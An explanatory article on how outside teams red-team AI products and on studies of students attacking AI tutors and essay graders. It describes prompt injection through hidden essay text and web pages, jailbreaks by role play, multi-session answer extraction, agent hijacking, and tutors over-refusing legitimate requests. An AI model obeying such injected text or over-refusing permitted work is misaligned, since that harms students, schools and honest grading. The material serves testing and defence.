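# External red teaming of AI systems: how outside teams test AI products and what happens to their findings

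## How an outside team tests an AI product

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. An external red team is a group of attackers who don't work for the developer. They may be contractors, government testers, academics, journalists or uninvited volunteers. In AI, the target is usually a product built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Failures include leaking a home address, giving dangerous advice and marking an exam unfairly. A finding is a documented failure, including the conditions that cause it.

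*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set red teams to work on classified computer systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had come from the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

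### How it differs from other tests

Red teaming resembles several other kinds of testing, and companies are not careful about the labels. In a penetration test, hired testers look for every vulnerability they can find, so that the owner has a secure baseline to build on. A red team in the older security sense simulates one targeted attack, which also shows whether the defenders notice and respond. 7ASecurity sells such tests, but the distinction it makes in *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) is common in the trade. AI developers use "red teaming" more loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as the structured use of people or AI to explore a new system's risks, which would also cover many penetration tests.

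A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model and scores the answers automatically. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British online safety regulator, describes a trial benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teams write their own attacks and change them as they learn, so their results, unlike benchmark scores, generally can't be used to rank models. But these new attacks can work much more often than existing ones, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it tried to hijack an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools such as a browser or an email account. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*,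 first published in January 2025.

A red team's output often becomes a benchmark. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. These results are useful for ranking models, but they can't show what a determined person would do after the first refusal.

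An audit compares a product and its paperwork with existing written requirements, such as a data protection law. If the product holds pupils' records, an auditor checks whether the company restricts access to them, while a red team tries to read them.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine flaw. The company sets the rules and the payments, and outside researchers choose what to test. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used a bounty to red team its AI features. It gave outside hackers descriptions of about a hundred kinds of forbidden image to try to produce, and paid them for each vulnerability. A Snap safety employee quoted by Ofcom was surprised that many of the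 hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Prize contests work similarly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 for people who can break models from leading developers, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

### Who the outsiders are and what they add

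OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms as external testers that a developer may bring in, and also mentions public contests. Ofcom adds governments, regulators and campaign groups. Some of these groups test products on their own initiative, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with six popular chatbots. The scale varies widely. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4, each for 10 to 40 hours and apparently at about $100 an hour, while Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months.

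Outside testers find problems that employees would miss, and Ahmad and colleagues give several examples. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, a risk that hardly existed before models could talk. Testers of DALL-E used "visual synonyms" to get round the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release. For the o1 models, working scientists judged how well the system could write protocols for biological experiments, which a software engineer isn't qualified to do.

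Ahmad and colleagues also list independence as a benefit, because outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But an invited team's independence is mostly limited to not being on the developer's payroll. OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, and the company chooses the testers, the version they see and what to tell the public afterwards. The white paper also mentions that red teamers may have research or business interests and benefit from early access to a model.

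Microsoft's argument for outside testing relies more on testers' knowledge than on their independence. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published on 27 July 2026, announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) with two parts. The company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, without telling them what to study, and it is building a network of specialists who will join its red teaming where its own staff lack the language, regional knowledge or technical expertise. An exercise in the Ofcom paper shows the kind of gap these specialists could fill. The safety firm ActiveFence had experts and native speakers produce over 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and some of the Bengali prompts used the phrasing of Bangladeshi nationalist abuse of Hindus. Few product teams have anyone who would think to test that phrasing. Because the university labs choose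 their own research, they may never test a Microsoft product, so findings about Microsoft's own systems will have to come mostly from the specialist network. The announcement contains no such findings so far.

### An example: a learning platform

A secondary school might buy a personalised learning platform for its pupils. The platform keeps a record of each pupil's name, age, marks, special needs and past mistakes, and retrieves lessons and web pages that suit the pupil. A tutor model uses the record and the retrieved material to chat with the pupil, while a separate model marks essays and writes feedback. Teachers follow their classes on a dashboard, and the platform connects to the school's email, calendar and file storage.

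The grader has to read whatever a pupil hands in, so a pupil could attack it through the essay, for example by adding white text on a white page that asks the grader for full marks. This is called prompt injection, where a model treats text as an instruction although its operator meant it as data. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or a web page. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes the same trick with hidden text in a job applicant's CV.

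It works because such products combine the developer's marking instructions and the essay into one run of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the instructions and the text to be marked. Databases once commonly had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers solved it by making the database handle commands and data separately. David C thinks language models may never get an equivalent fix, and advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. On the platform, that would mean allowing the grader only to propose a mark for the one essay it is given.

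A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. The user might ask the model to play a character, tell it to avoid words used to refuse, or bury the request in irrelevant text. The tutor model presumably has a rule against doing pupils' homework for them. If a pupil uses a jailbreak to get around that rule, the result is answer leakage, which means the model discloses a solution the pupil should have worked out alone.

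Private data can leak through an ordinary software error, without any fault in the AI. Suppose the dashboard checks that a visitor has logged in but not which class that visitor teaches. Then anyone with an account might be able to open any learner record in the school. An error like this, which lets someone read or change records they have no right to, is called an access-control flaw. The AI parts add a second route. Content retrieval could fetch a web page with hidden instructions telling the tutor model, which can read the learner record, to email it outside the school. This combination can leak data even if each part works as designed.

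Even without an attacker, the grader might write vaguer praise, or ask for less, when a pupil's name suggests a particular ethnic group. Testers check for this with a paired-prompt test, which compares the outputs for inputs that differ only in a personal attribute. In this case, they submit the same essay twice under two different names. Ahmad and colleagues suggest several questions for red teamers, including whether a model shows bias when people use it for decisions on educational access.

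### Permission, threat model and access

Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into four phases: planning it, running it, analysing the results and acting on them. It estimated the work for a hypothetical exercise in which a social media service popular with children tests a new chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. Running the attacks accounted for less than half of the total, 55 of 143 person-days. The estimate excludes computing costs and whatever the service then spends on fixes.

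Planning begins with a written agreement between the developer and the team on which parts of the product the team may attack, which accounts it may use, when testing will take place, and when the team must stop. On a platform for schools, a sensible agreement would supply invented pupils with invented records. It would also put connected email and storage services off limits unless their owners consent, and give testers a number to ring if they come across real data. The developer's consent doesn't make every test legal. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK even for a tester, so Ofcom passes on a suggestion to check separately whether a model will produce pornography and whether it will depict children.

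Uninvited teams have no agreement with the developer, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that these risks lead many researchers to keep quiet about flaws. This is the argument for a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith within set rules.

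The team next writes a threat model, a reasoned list of what could go wrong and who might cause it. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In Ofcom's version, the team writes personas, such as an ordinary user who runs into harmful content by accident, a bad actor who looks for it, and someone who probes the filters with misspellings and code words. For the learning platform, the personas would include a pupil who wants a better mark, a stranger who wants the records, and a pupil who does nothing unusual and gets worse feedback than a classmate. Without the third persona, the team would not think to run a paired-prompt test.

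Then there is the question of what the testers get their hands on. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| What testers receive | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | The raw abilities of the model | Behaviour of the product that people will use; such models are also awkward to work with |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | Safeguards that come later |
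| Model before release, with safeguards in and around it | Whether the surrounding filters hold too | Possibly the monitoring and rule enforcement of the live service |
| Released product | Everything a real user meets, including connected tools | The chance to fix problems before users arrive |

No single row is best. By having a team test a version without safeguards, the developer can learn how bad things could get if every filter failed, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Uninvited testers nearly always use the public interface, the bottom row. A team can send thousands of prompts by script through an API, while testing through the ordinary user interface is closer to what users do.

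Source code is a separate kind of access, more familiar from conventional security work. It lets a tester read the rule that decides who may open a learner record, instead of inferring it from how the dashboard behaves. If the platform's maker offers only a chat window to the tutor model, the team will learn a fair amount about jailbreaks but almost nothing about who can open the records.

### Attack and record

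People write the first attacks by hand because they can follow a hunch. If prompts that ask for a story get further than direct questions, a human tester can write more of them. Software then generates variations on the prompts that work. In Ofcom's eating disorder exercise, the team writes its own prompts first and has a language model vary them until there are 10,000. Automation saves a great deal of time, given that Anthropic needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from its crowdworkers. But it can lack variety. OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that failed. People have limits too, and one of Ofcom's interviewees put the "saturation point" for a person reviewing outputs at about 20 hours.

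A good record lets someone else repeat the attack. OpenAI's testers hand in the exact prompts and responses, the category of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. For the structure of an attack, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the scheme that Microsoft's internal red team uses. It has five parts, and "tactics, techniques and procedures" is the security trade's phrase for how an attacker goes about things, from broad aim down to exact steps. Their example is an assistant that summarises email, and the hidden line in the essay fits the same form:

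| Part of the scheme | Email assistant | Learning platform |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's email | Grader |
| Actor | Scammer | Pupil who wants a better mark |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Email with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link | Essay with a hidden instruction about the mark |
| Weakness | Model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data | The same |
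| Impact | User clicks, and loses data or picks up malicious software | False mark enters the learner record and the dashboard |

The scheme is useful because it separates the weakness from the impact. The weakness is the same in both columns and will probably remain after any particular repair. The impact depends on what the developer has connected to the model, which the developer can change within days. The actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the scheme can describe a biased grade as well as a theft.

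### Counting successes

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If 30 of 200 doctored essays get a higher mark than their clean copies, the rate is 15%. But language models normally choose each token partly at random, so an AI grader may give the same essay 62 today and 66 tomorrow, and some doctored essays will score higher by chance. To tell these from successful attacks, the team also has to have the grader mark the clean copies several times.

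Randomness also helps an attacker who keeps trying. If each try works independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 tries.

CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. It tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would have succeeded almost every time. The rate reached only 80%, so some attacks must hardly ever work however often they are repeated, and the average combines easy and hard targets.

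The number of attempts to allow depends on the product. A pupil who submits a final essay gets one attempt. If the platform also gives feedback on drafts, the pupil can keep adjusting the hidden line until the mark changes, so the success rate after 25 attempts is closer to the real risk.

A string of failures calls for the same caution. When 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% confidence limit (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). Bias tests also need repetition, because they measure a tendency, and a single generated picture of a male boss can't establish one. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the same prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias.

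The rate also depends on who is trying. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with the American and British government institutes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Agents built on every model were hijacked at least once. The rate in such a contest includes every clumsy first try, so a model can have a low rate even if one skilled entrant can break it at will. Comparing models is more informative. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks effective against the sturdier models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, and that the reverse did not hold.

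### Severity, report and response

Teams rate severity separately from success rate, because an attack that rarely works can still do serious harm. They usually consider both the harm and how easily someone could cause it. In CAISI's five tasks, file theft rarely worked but would worry an owner far more than a stray email. Attempts to get the agent to run a malicious program often worked, and the harm was also serious. On the learning platform, a flaw that exposes every learner record once a year ranks above a hidden line that raises one essay by a grade every week.

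The outside team and the developer need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, or the developer will argue about it afterwards. Oathout and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, advise scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. This distinguishes a mild request that draws a dangerous answer from a dangerous request that draws a mild one. Refusing a legitimate question also counts as a failure, so a tutor model that won't discuss the Holocaust with a history class fails regardless of its safety score. ActiveFence uses a five-point scale that separates proper refusals from answers that are harmless only because the model failed to recognise the request. Such an answer may become harmful once the model improves.

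The team then sends its report to the developer. A team without a contract usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The developer may respond with a countermeasure, such as retraining the model, filtering its inputs or outputs, cutting a connection or postponing the launch. Ofcom's interviewees said that firms find this stage hard and sometimes skip it in their hurry to release. One expert added that firms are less inclined to fix a failure that takes a very long conversation to produce, say more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave like that. That reasoning holds for a search engine but not for a tutor model, which talks to the same pupil for a whole school year and can reach 20 exchanges in one evening's homework. The retest follows the countermeasure and repeats the attack along with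 variants of it, because an adaptive attacker will study the countermeasure and change method to defeat it.

### Is the model the right thing to test?

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has narrowed to finding bad outputs from models. They argue that red teaming in the military was an exercise in critical thinking that questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. They want red teams to work across seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. They call this macro-level red teaming, to distinguish it from micro-level work on the model alone. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Later, it would examine the training data, the company's incentives, how users come to over-rely on the product, and what happens to the data when the product shuts down.

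An earlier paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), made a similar criticism. It surveyed recent exercises and the research literature, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", which gives the appearance of safety without providing it.

Testing the whole product is a good answer to part of the complaint. Microsoft's red team did this with an application that used AI to process video, and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. The flaw could have let an attacker gain wider privileges on the system, according to Microsoft's summary of the Bullwinkel paper. Prompting the model would not have revealed it. On the learning platform, a product-level test covers the dashboard and the email connection, and it can include people too. The team could put a few manipulated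 marks on the dashboard and see whether teachers notice.

The rest of the complaint is valid, especially for outside teams. A developer normally brings them in when the product is nearly finished and sets the scope of their work. They can show that the grader is easy to fool, but their contract almost never covers whether a school should let software grade essays at all, and by then the school may already have paid for it. It is hard to say how much macro-level red teaming would help, since Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but report no trial of it. It would certainly need access that few companies give outsiders, such as planning documents, staff interviews and a say in the design before it is fixed.

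## AI tutors and automated graders manipulated by students

Students who want answers or marks without doing the work have good reason to attack educational software. Researchers, mostly at universities, have tested AI tutors and graders by imitating these students. These external red teams work uninvited and test models that anyone can download or rent.

### Getting the answer out of a tutor

Answer leakage can look helpful. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 and asks whether *x* is 2. A good tutor tells the student to put 2 into the equation and check the result, while a bad one replies that *x* is 5 and shows every step. The second reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the student nothing to do. Earlier research on tutoring software linked this kind of shortcut to poorer learning.

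Language models tend to give students the solution because their developers train them to be helpful. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, April 2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT gave away the solution in 66% of tutoring conversations. The 2026 paper measures what happens when students actively try to get it.

One language model acted as the tutor and another as the student, working through 240 school-level math word problems. The tutor had the correct answers and was told never to reveal them. Its instructions also warned that the student would beg, pretend to be stuck and ask misleading questions. After each message, a simple filter looked for the digits of the answer, and a third model judged whether the message gave the answer away. Two people checked samples of the third model's decisions and mostly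 agreed with them.

The attacks fell into six groups. In the three crude ones, the student demanded the answer, expressed distress, or offered a wrong answer hoping to be corrected. In the other three, which relied on persuasion, the student invented a context (such as a bogus statistic about the harm of withholding answers), appealed to trust and rapport, or reframed the request so that revealing the answer seemed like a sensible next step in the lesson.

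Invented context worked best, getting six tutor models to leak the answer in 74% of conversations on average. Distress worked worst, at 47%. Results varied widely between tutors. Blunt demands got the answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 77% of the time, but from the larger Qwen2.5-32B only 6% of the time. Invented context still got the answer from the larger model in 71% of conversations, so a tester who tried only blunt demands would have thought it nearly safe.

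In this first experiment, the student sent prepared messages and ignored the tutor's replies. A real student would respond to them, so the researchers next told a language model to play a dishonest student and improvise. The model did this poorly. With Qwen2.5-32B as the tutor, the simulated student worked out the answer itself in 75% of conversations, usually by following the hints, and the tutor revealed it in only 4%. The student model cheated least on the easiest problems, which it could solve itself. Its developers had presumably trained it to cooperate and solve problems, just as the tutor's had. When testers use an off-the-shelf model as the student, a 4% leak rate may therefore only show that the model made little effort to cheat.

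To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model as an attacker. They generated its training conversations from 1,000 other problems, with the student using one of the six techniques at random in each turn. The attacker rarely solved the problem itself, and it got far more answers out of most tutors. The computing for the whole study cost about $200.

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each tutor leaked the answer. The last two columns show results for two defences against the trained attacker. A dash means the study reports no result.

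| Tutor | Student model told to cheat | Student model trained to attack | Trained attacker, tutor reasons first | Trained attacker, second model checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 34 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 82 | 38 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | 70 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| MathDial-SFT (trained for teaching) | 40 | 70 | – | – |
| SocraticLM (trained for teaching) | 34 | 70 | – | – |
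| TutorRL-7B (trained for teaching) | 17 | 83 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 5 | – | – |

The three models that other researchers had trained for teaching leaked about as much as the ordinary ones. Larger models didn't reliably leak less either, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked more than the 32-billion one. GPT-5 was the exception, but its figure depends on a narrow definition of a leak. In one conversation it told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11, which the researchers didn't count as a leak because it hadn't stated the answer.

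The attacker also got answers from Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics, succeeding in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy and in 88% of those about programming. In the programming conversations, the tutor often started with sensible guidance, then gave fragments of code and finally joined them into a working program. A good programming hint is often a piece of the solution, so it is hard to say where a human tutor would have stopped.

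One defence has the tutor write a private plan for guiding the student before it replies. The other has a second model check the draft reply for the answer and a third rewrite the reply if necessary. The defences nearly eliminated leaks from some tutors, but Qwen2.5-7B still leaked in 38% of conversations with the better defence, and in 41% when the subject was programming. Both defences depend on the model detecting what it is giving away, which a weak model often can't do. The retest used the same attacker as before, so it doesn't cover a student who has studied the defence.

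### Which students should get the answer?

A tutor that refused to answer anything would have had a perfect score in that experiment. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, also measured the opposite error, withholding a solution from a student who is ready for it. A student who has mastered matrix multiplication, for example, may reasonably want to skip the arithmetic or check a result.

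SHAPE contains 9,087 pairs of a simulated student and a linear algebra question. It uses a map of 211 concepts that shows which ones depend on which others. Each simulated student has a set of mastered concepts. The tutor may give the solution only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires, including all prerequisites. Otherwise, it should ask about one of the missing concepts.

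The team tried two jailbreaks, one that forbade the model to refuse and one that asked it to play a role. The middle columns below show the percentage of cases in which a tutor correctly withheld the solution from an unprepared student. The last column shows the percentage in which it gave a prepared student the solution, with no attack.

| Tutor | Withheld, no attack | Withheld, refusals forbidden | Withheld, role play | Solution given to prepared student |
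|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 90 | 74 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 32 | 24 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 17 | 4 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 66 | 39 |
| Qwen3-80B | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Qwen3-80B's results show why testers need to measure both kinds of error. Without an attack, the model withheld the solution from 99% of unprepared students, but also from 99% of prepared ones. Under attack, it gave the solution to nearly everyone. It did not distinguish between the two groups in either condition. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished between them in ordinary conversation, but not under attack.

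The SHAPE team's defence moves the decision to teach or solve from the tutor model to a short program. One model lists the concepts that the question needs, the program compares the list with the student's record, and the next model teaches or solves according to the result. With this defence, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld the solution from 92% of unprepared students under the more damaging of the two jailbreaks, up from 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 77%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose only from 0% to 1%, probably because it doesn't follow instructions well enough.

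SHAPE assumes that the system knows exactly what each student has mastered. A school platform would have to estimate this from past work, some of which may have come from the tutor. If the estimate is too high, the tutor gives away the solution while still following its rules, and the student doesn't need a jailbreak. Linear algebra is also unusually tidy, and the team acknowledges that such a map would be much harder to draw for history or philosophy.

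SafeTutors covers a broader range of ways a tutor might damage learning. Hazra and colleagues drew up 11 categories of harm, including dependence on the tutor, neglected misconceptions and false information. They tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in which the student pushed a little further each turn. A panel of three models judged the replies.

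The best-known figure from the study is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations. This category covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. It doesn't measure how often the AI gives away answers, which Hazra and colleagues report separately and only for single exchanges. Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 38% of its chemistry replies, while the lowest rates among the models were about 15%. False information fell from 61% in single exchanges to 12% in conversations.

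The conversations were longer than the single exchanges, but the researchers had also written them to escalate towards a particular harm. So the rise doesn't show that long conversations are harmful in themselves, or that an ordinary student would meet harm at anything like these rates. It does show that a tutor's first reply is a poor guide to its later ones. The results from the trained attacker also support this, since Qwen2.5-32B leaked only after about 11 turns on average.

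### Answers collected over several sessions

All of these tests cover a single conversation, but a student can start a new one. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) studied three ways a student can exploit this: asking for one step of the solution in each session, asking for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers, and trying again in a new session after a refusal.

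One of their problems is about a bus that travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, with a fare of 7 cents per kilometre. The solution has four steps, which find the first distance (162 km), the second distance (82 km), their sum (244 km) and the fare (1,708 cents). A student can ask for one of these numbers per session, so that no single request looks much like cheating. A student can also ask for a worked solution to another bus problem, supposedly for practice, and learn the whole method without seeing any of these numbers.

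The defence is a ledger, a lasting record for each student of what the tutor has disclosed. For every problem it stores the steps of the solution, the set *D* of values that the tutor has revealed, and the set *M* of methods, such as addition or multiplication, that it has demonstrated in worked solutions. Before a reply goes out, the system works out what the student could now derive. This is the smallest set *C* that satisfies

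*C* = *D* ∪ {steps whose method is in *M* and whose inputs are all in *C*}.

The system blocks the reply if *C* would include the final answer or cover more than a set share (one half in the main experiments) of the steps the student has not yet done alone.

On the bus problem, the tutor may reveal the first and second distances, which are two of the four steps. It may not then reveal the sum, even a week later in another session, because three steps is more than half. The practice solution fails immediately because it demonstrates both multiplication and addition, from which the student could derive every step, including the fare.

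The system compares the ledger with the tutor's draft reply and ignores the wording of the student's request, so rewording the request achieves nothing. If a student changes the numbers in a problem, the system can still recognise it by the pattern of its steps.

Muttineni and colleagues tested this with two small models as tutors and 60 problems. Without the ledger, the request for a renumbered problem worked 58% of the time on one tutor and every time on the other. A check that started afresh in each session made no difference, but the ledger cut the rates to 8% and 18%. Against the piece-by-piece requests that give the paper its title, the ledger did no better than the per-session check, which reduced leaks to 6% and 7%. In a simulation with longer problems and 12 sessions, the ledger reduced these leaks, but only from 34% to 25%.

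Most of the remaining leaks came from the model that breaks a problem into steps, which recognised 82% of the renumbered copies. When the researchers used weaker models for this job, 20% and 43% of the attacks succeeded.

It is also debatable whether a worked example with different numbers is an attack, since teachers often use them. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes a similar checking system that can allow such examples. Muttineni and colleagues report that their scripted honest students still finished 98% of the problems with the ledger in place, but those students only asked for hints and single steps. The 98% therefore leaves out students who ask for a similar problem to practise on, whom this defence is most likely to frustrate.

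### Why an answer can change its own mark

A tutor may need to withhold the answer, whereas a grader must read whatever the student submits and may take part of that text as an instruction. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) examined how a prompt injection affects the inner workings of one small grader, Qwen3-4B. They measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. When they added an injected sentence to an answer, the model gave that sentence more attention than it gave the marking criteria, which received less attention than before.

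Their June 2026 study used 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, and five models did the grading. The researchers imagined a student in an exam who submits once and doesn't know the question or the marking criteria in advance, so has to prepare a text that works on any question. This restriction is sensible, and it makes the results more worrying because one student could find such a text and pass it on to a whole year group.

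They tried three kinds of injected text:

- Short lines that a person wrote by hand. These claimed, for example, that the criteria had changed or that the grader was now playing a lenient teacher.
- Lines that another AI model wrote and then revised over several rounds, using the marks from practice questions as feedback.
- A block of 32 invented examples in which poor answers, at least one of them blank, received full marks and warm praise.

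The third text contains invented examples of marked answers instead of a command. They imitate the few marked answers that many grading systems include to show the model what standard to apply.

On average, the injected text raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts, and the invented examples were the most effective. The lines revised by an AI did worse than the handwritten ones in most cases. The attacking model could see from the mark that a line had failed but not why, so it had little to guide its revisions. Both kinds of short line succeeded less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, but the invented examples worked on it too.

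The size of the gain is more informative than the success rate, because Li and colleagues counted any increase as a success, and marks vary a little by chance. They reduced this problem by averaging five gradings of each answer. Depending on the set of questions, the handwritten lines raised Gemini 3 Flash's marks by 20% to 76% of the scale, which is far beyond chance and enough to turn a fail into a good pass.

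One defence was to add a warning to the grader's instructions. The most effective warning came before the student's answer and instructed the model to treat everything between two markers as material to be graded. Warnings placed after the answer were less effective, perhaps because the model had already processed the injected text as an instruction. The warning changed honest students' marks by less than 1%, but it didn't fully prevent manipulation. With all the warnings in place, the handwritten lines still added 32% of the scale on Gemini 3 Flash and 55% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Claude, the same lines slightly lowered the average mark.

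The other defence was a guard model, a separate program that screens each answer for injections before the grader sees it. The best one, PIGuard, caught 94% of the answers with handwritten lines and 78% of those with invented examples. With PIGuard in place, the invented examples still raised between 15% and 23% of marks, depending on the grader. Those figures assume that every answer it caught got the mark it would have had without the injection, which in practice requires a person or another program to remove the injected text before grading.

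### The Estonian school-leaving essays

Estonia is moving its national school-leaving exams onto computers. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help mark the essays, using essays from a national trial exam held in spring 2024. For ninth-grade essays, four of the five models gave marks within the range set by two human markers more than half the time. The researchers concluded that AI-assisted marking is feasible if people remain responsible for the result.

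They also ran a small side experiment on prompt injection. They took 100 random ninth-grade essays, added a sentence at the end of each telling the grader to give the maximum mark, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade both versions. The altered essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. Human markers had given the ninth-grade essays an average of about 16, so the average gain would lift a typical essay to 22 or 23.

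The grading prompt had no protection, not even a line telling the model to ignore instructions inside the essay. The grader also read each essay nine times, once for each marking criterion, so the added sentence had nine chances to work. Karjus and colleagues tried only one sentence on one model from 2025, with no pupil's real mark at stake, and they say it was not a systematic analysis. The result is a fair estimate of what happens when a school gives a model a pile of essays and a simple prompt, but not of how a carefully built exam system would perform.

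Karjus and colleagues rely most on human review for protection, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how an exam board arranges it. Among other things, they suggest pairing a human marker with a model. The Estonian upper-secondary exam already uses two human markers, averages their marks and calls in a third if they differ by more than 30%. An injected sentence raises the model's mark by an average of 24% of the scale. If the board kept the 30% rule, many doctored essays could pass without a third reading, and the student would keep half the gain, unless the human marker noticed the sentence and reported it.

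Their other suggestion is to let the model mark everything first and send people the borderline cases. This saves more work but is riskier, because a successful injection produces a confident high mark that nobody would think to check. The researchers recognise that the board would need a separate search for injected text.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Karjus and colleagues conclude that fully automated marking of important exams would not be acceptable. But *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

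### Would this work on a product?

None of these experiments attacked a tutor or grader that a school can buy. The SHAPE team wanted to include ChatGPT's Study Mode and Google's LearnLM, which are built for learning, but couldn't query them with a script, so it imitated them with published or widely circulated prompts. The other teams wrote their own instructions for general models or used research models. The percentages therefore apply to components under test conditions, and a commercial product could do better or worse.

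Some products will probably do better. Many of the worst results come from small open models, and a company that sells tutoring can afford a stronger one and add filters like those described above. Length limits would also block some attacks. For example, a block of 32 invented examples wouldn't fit into an answer box that accepts 300 words.

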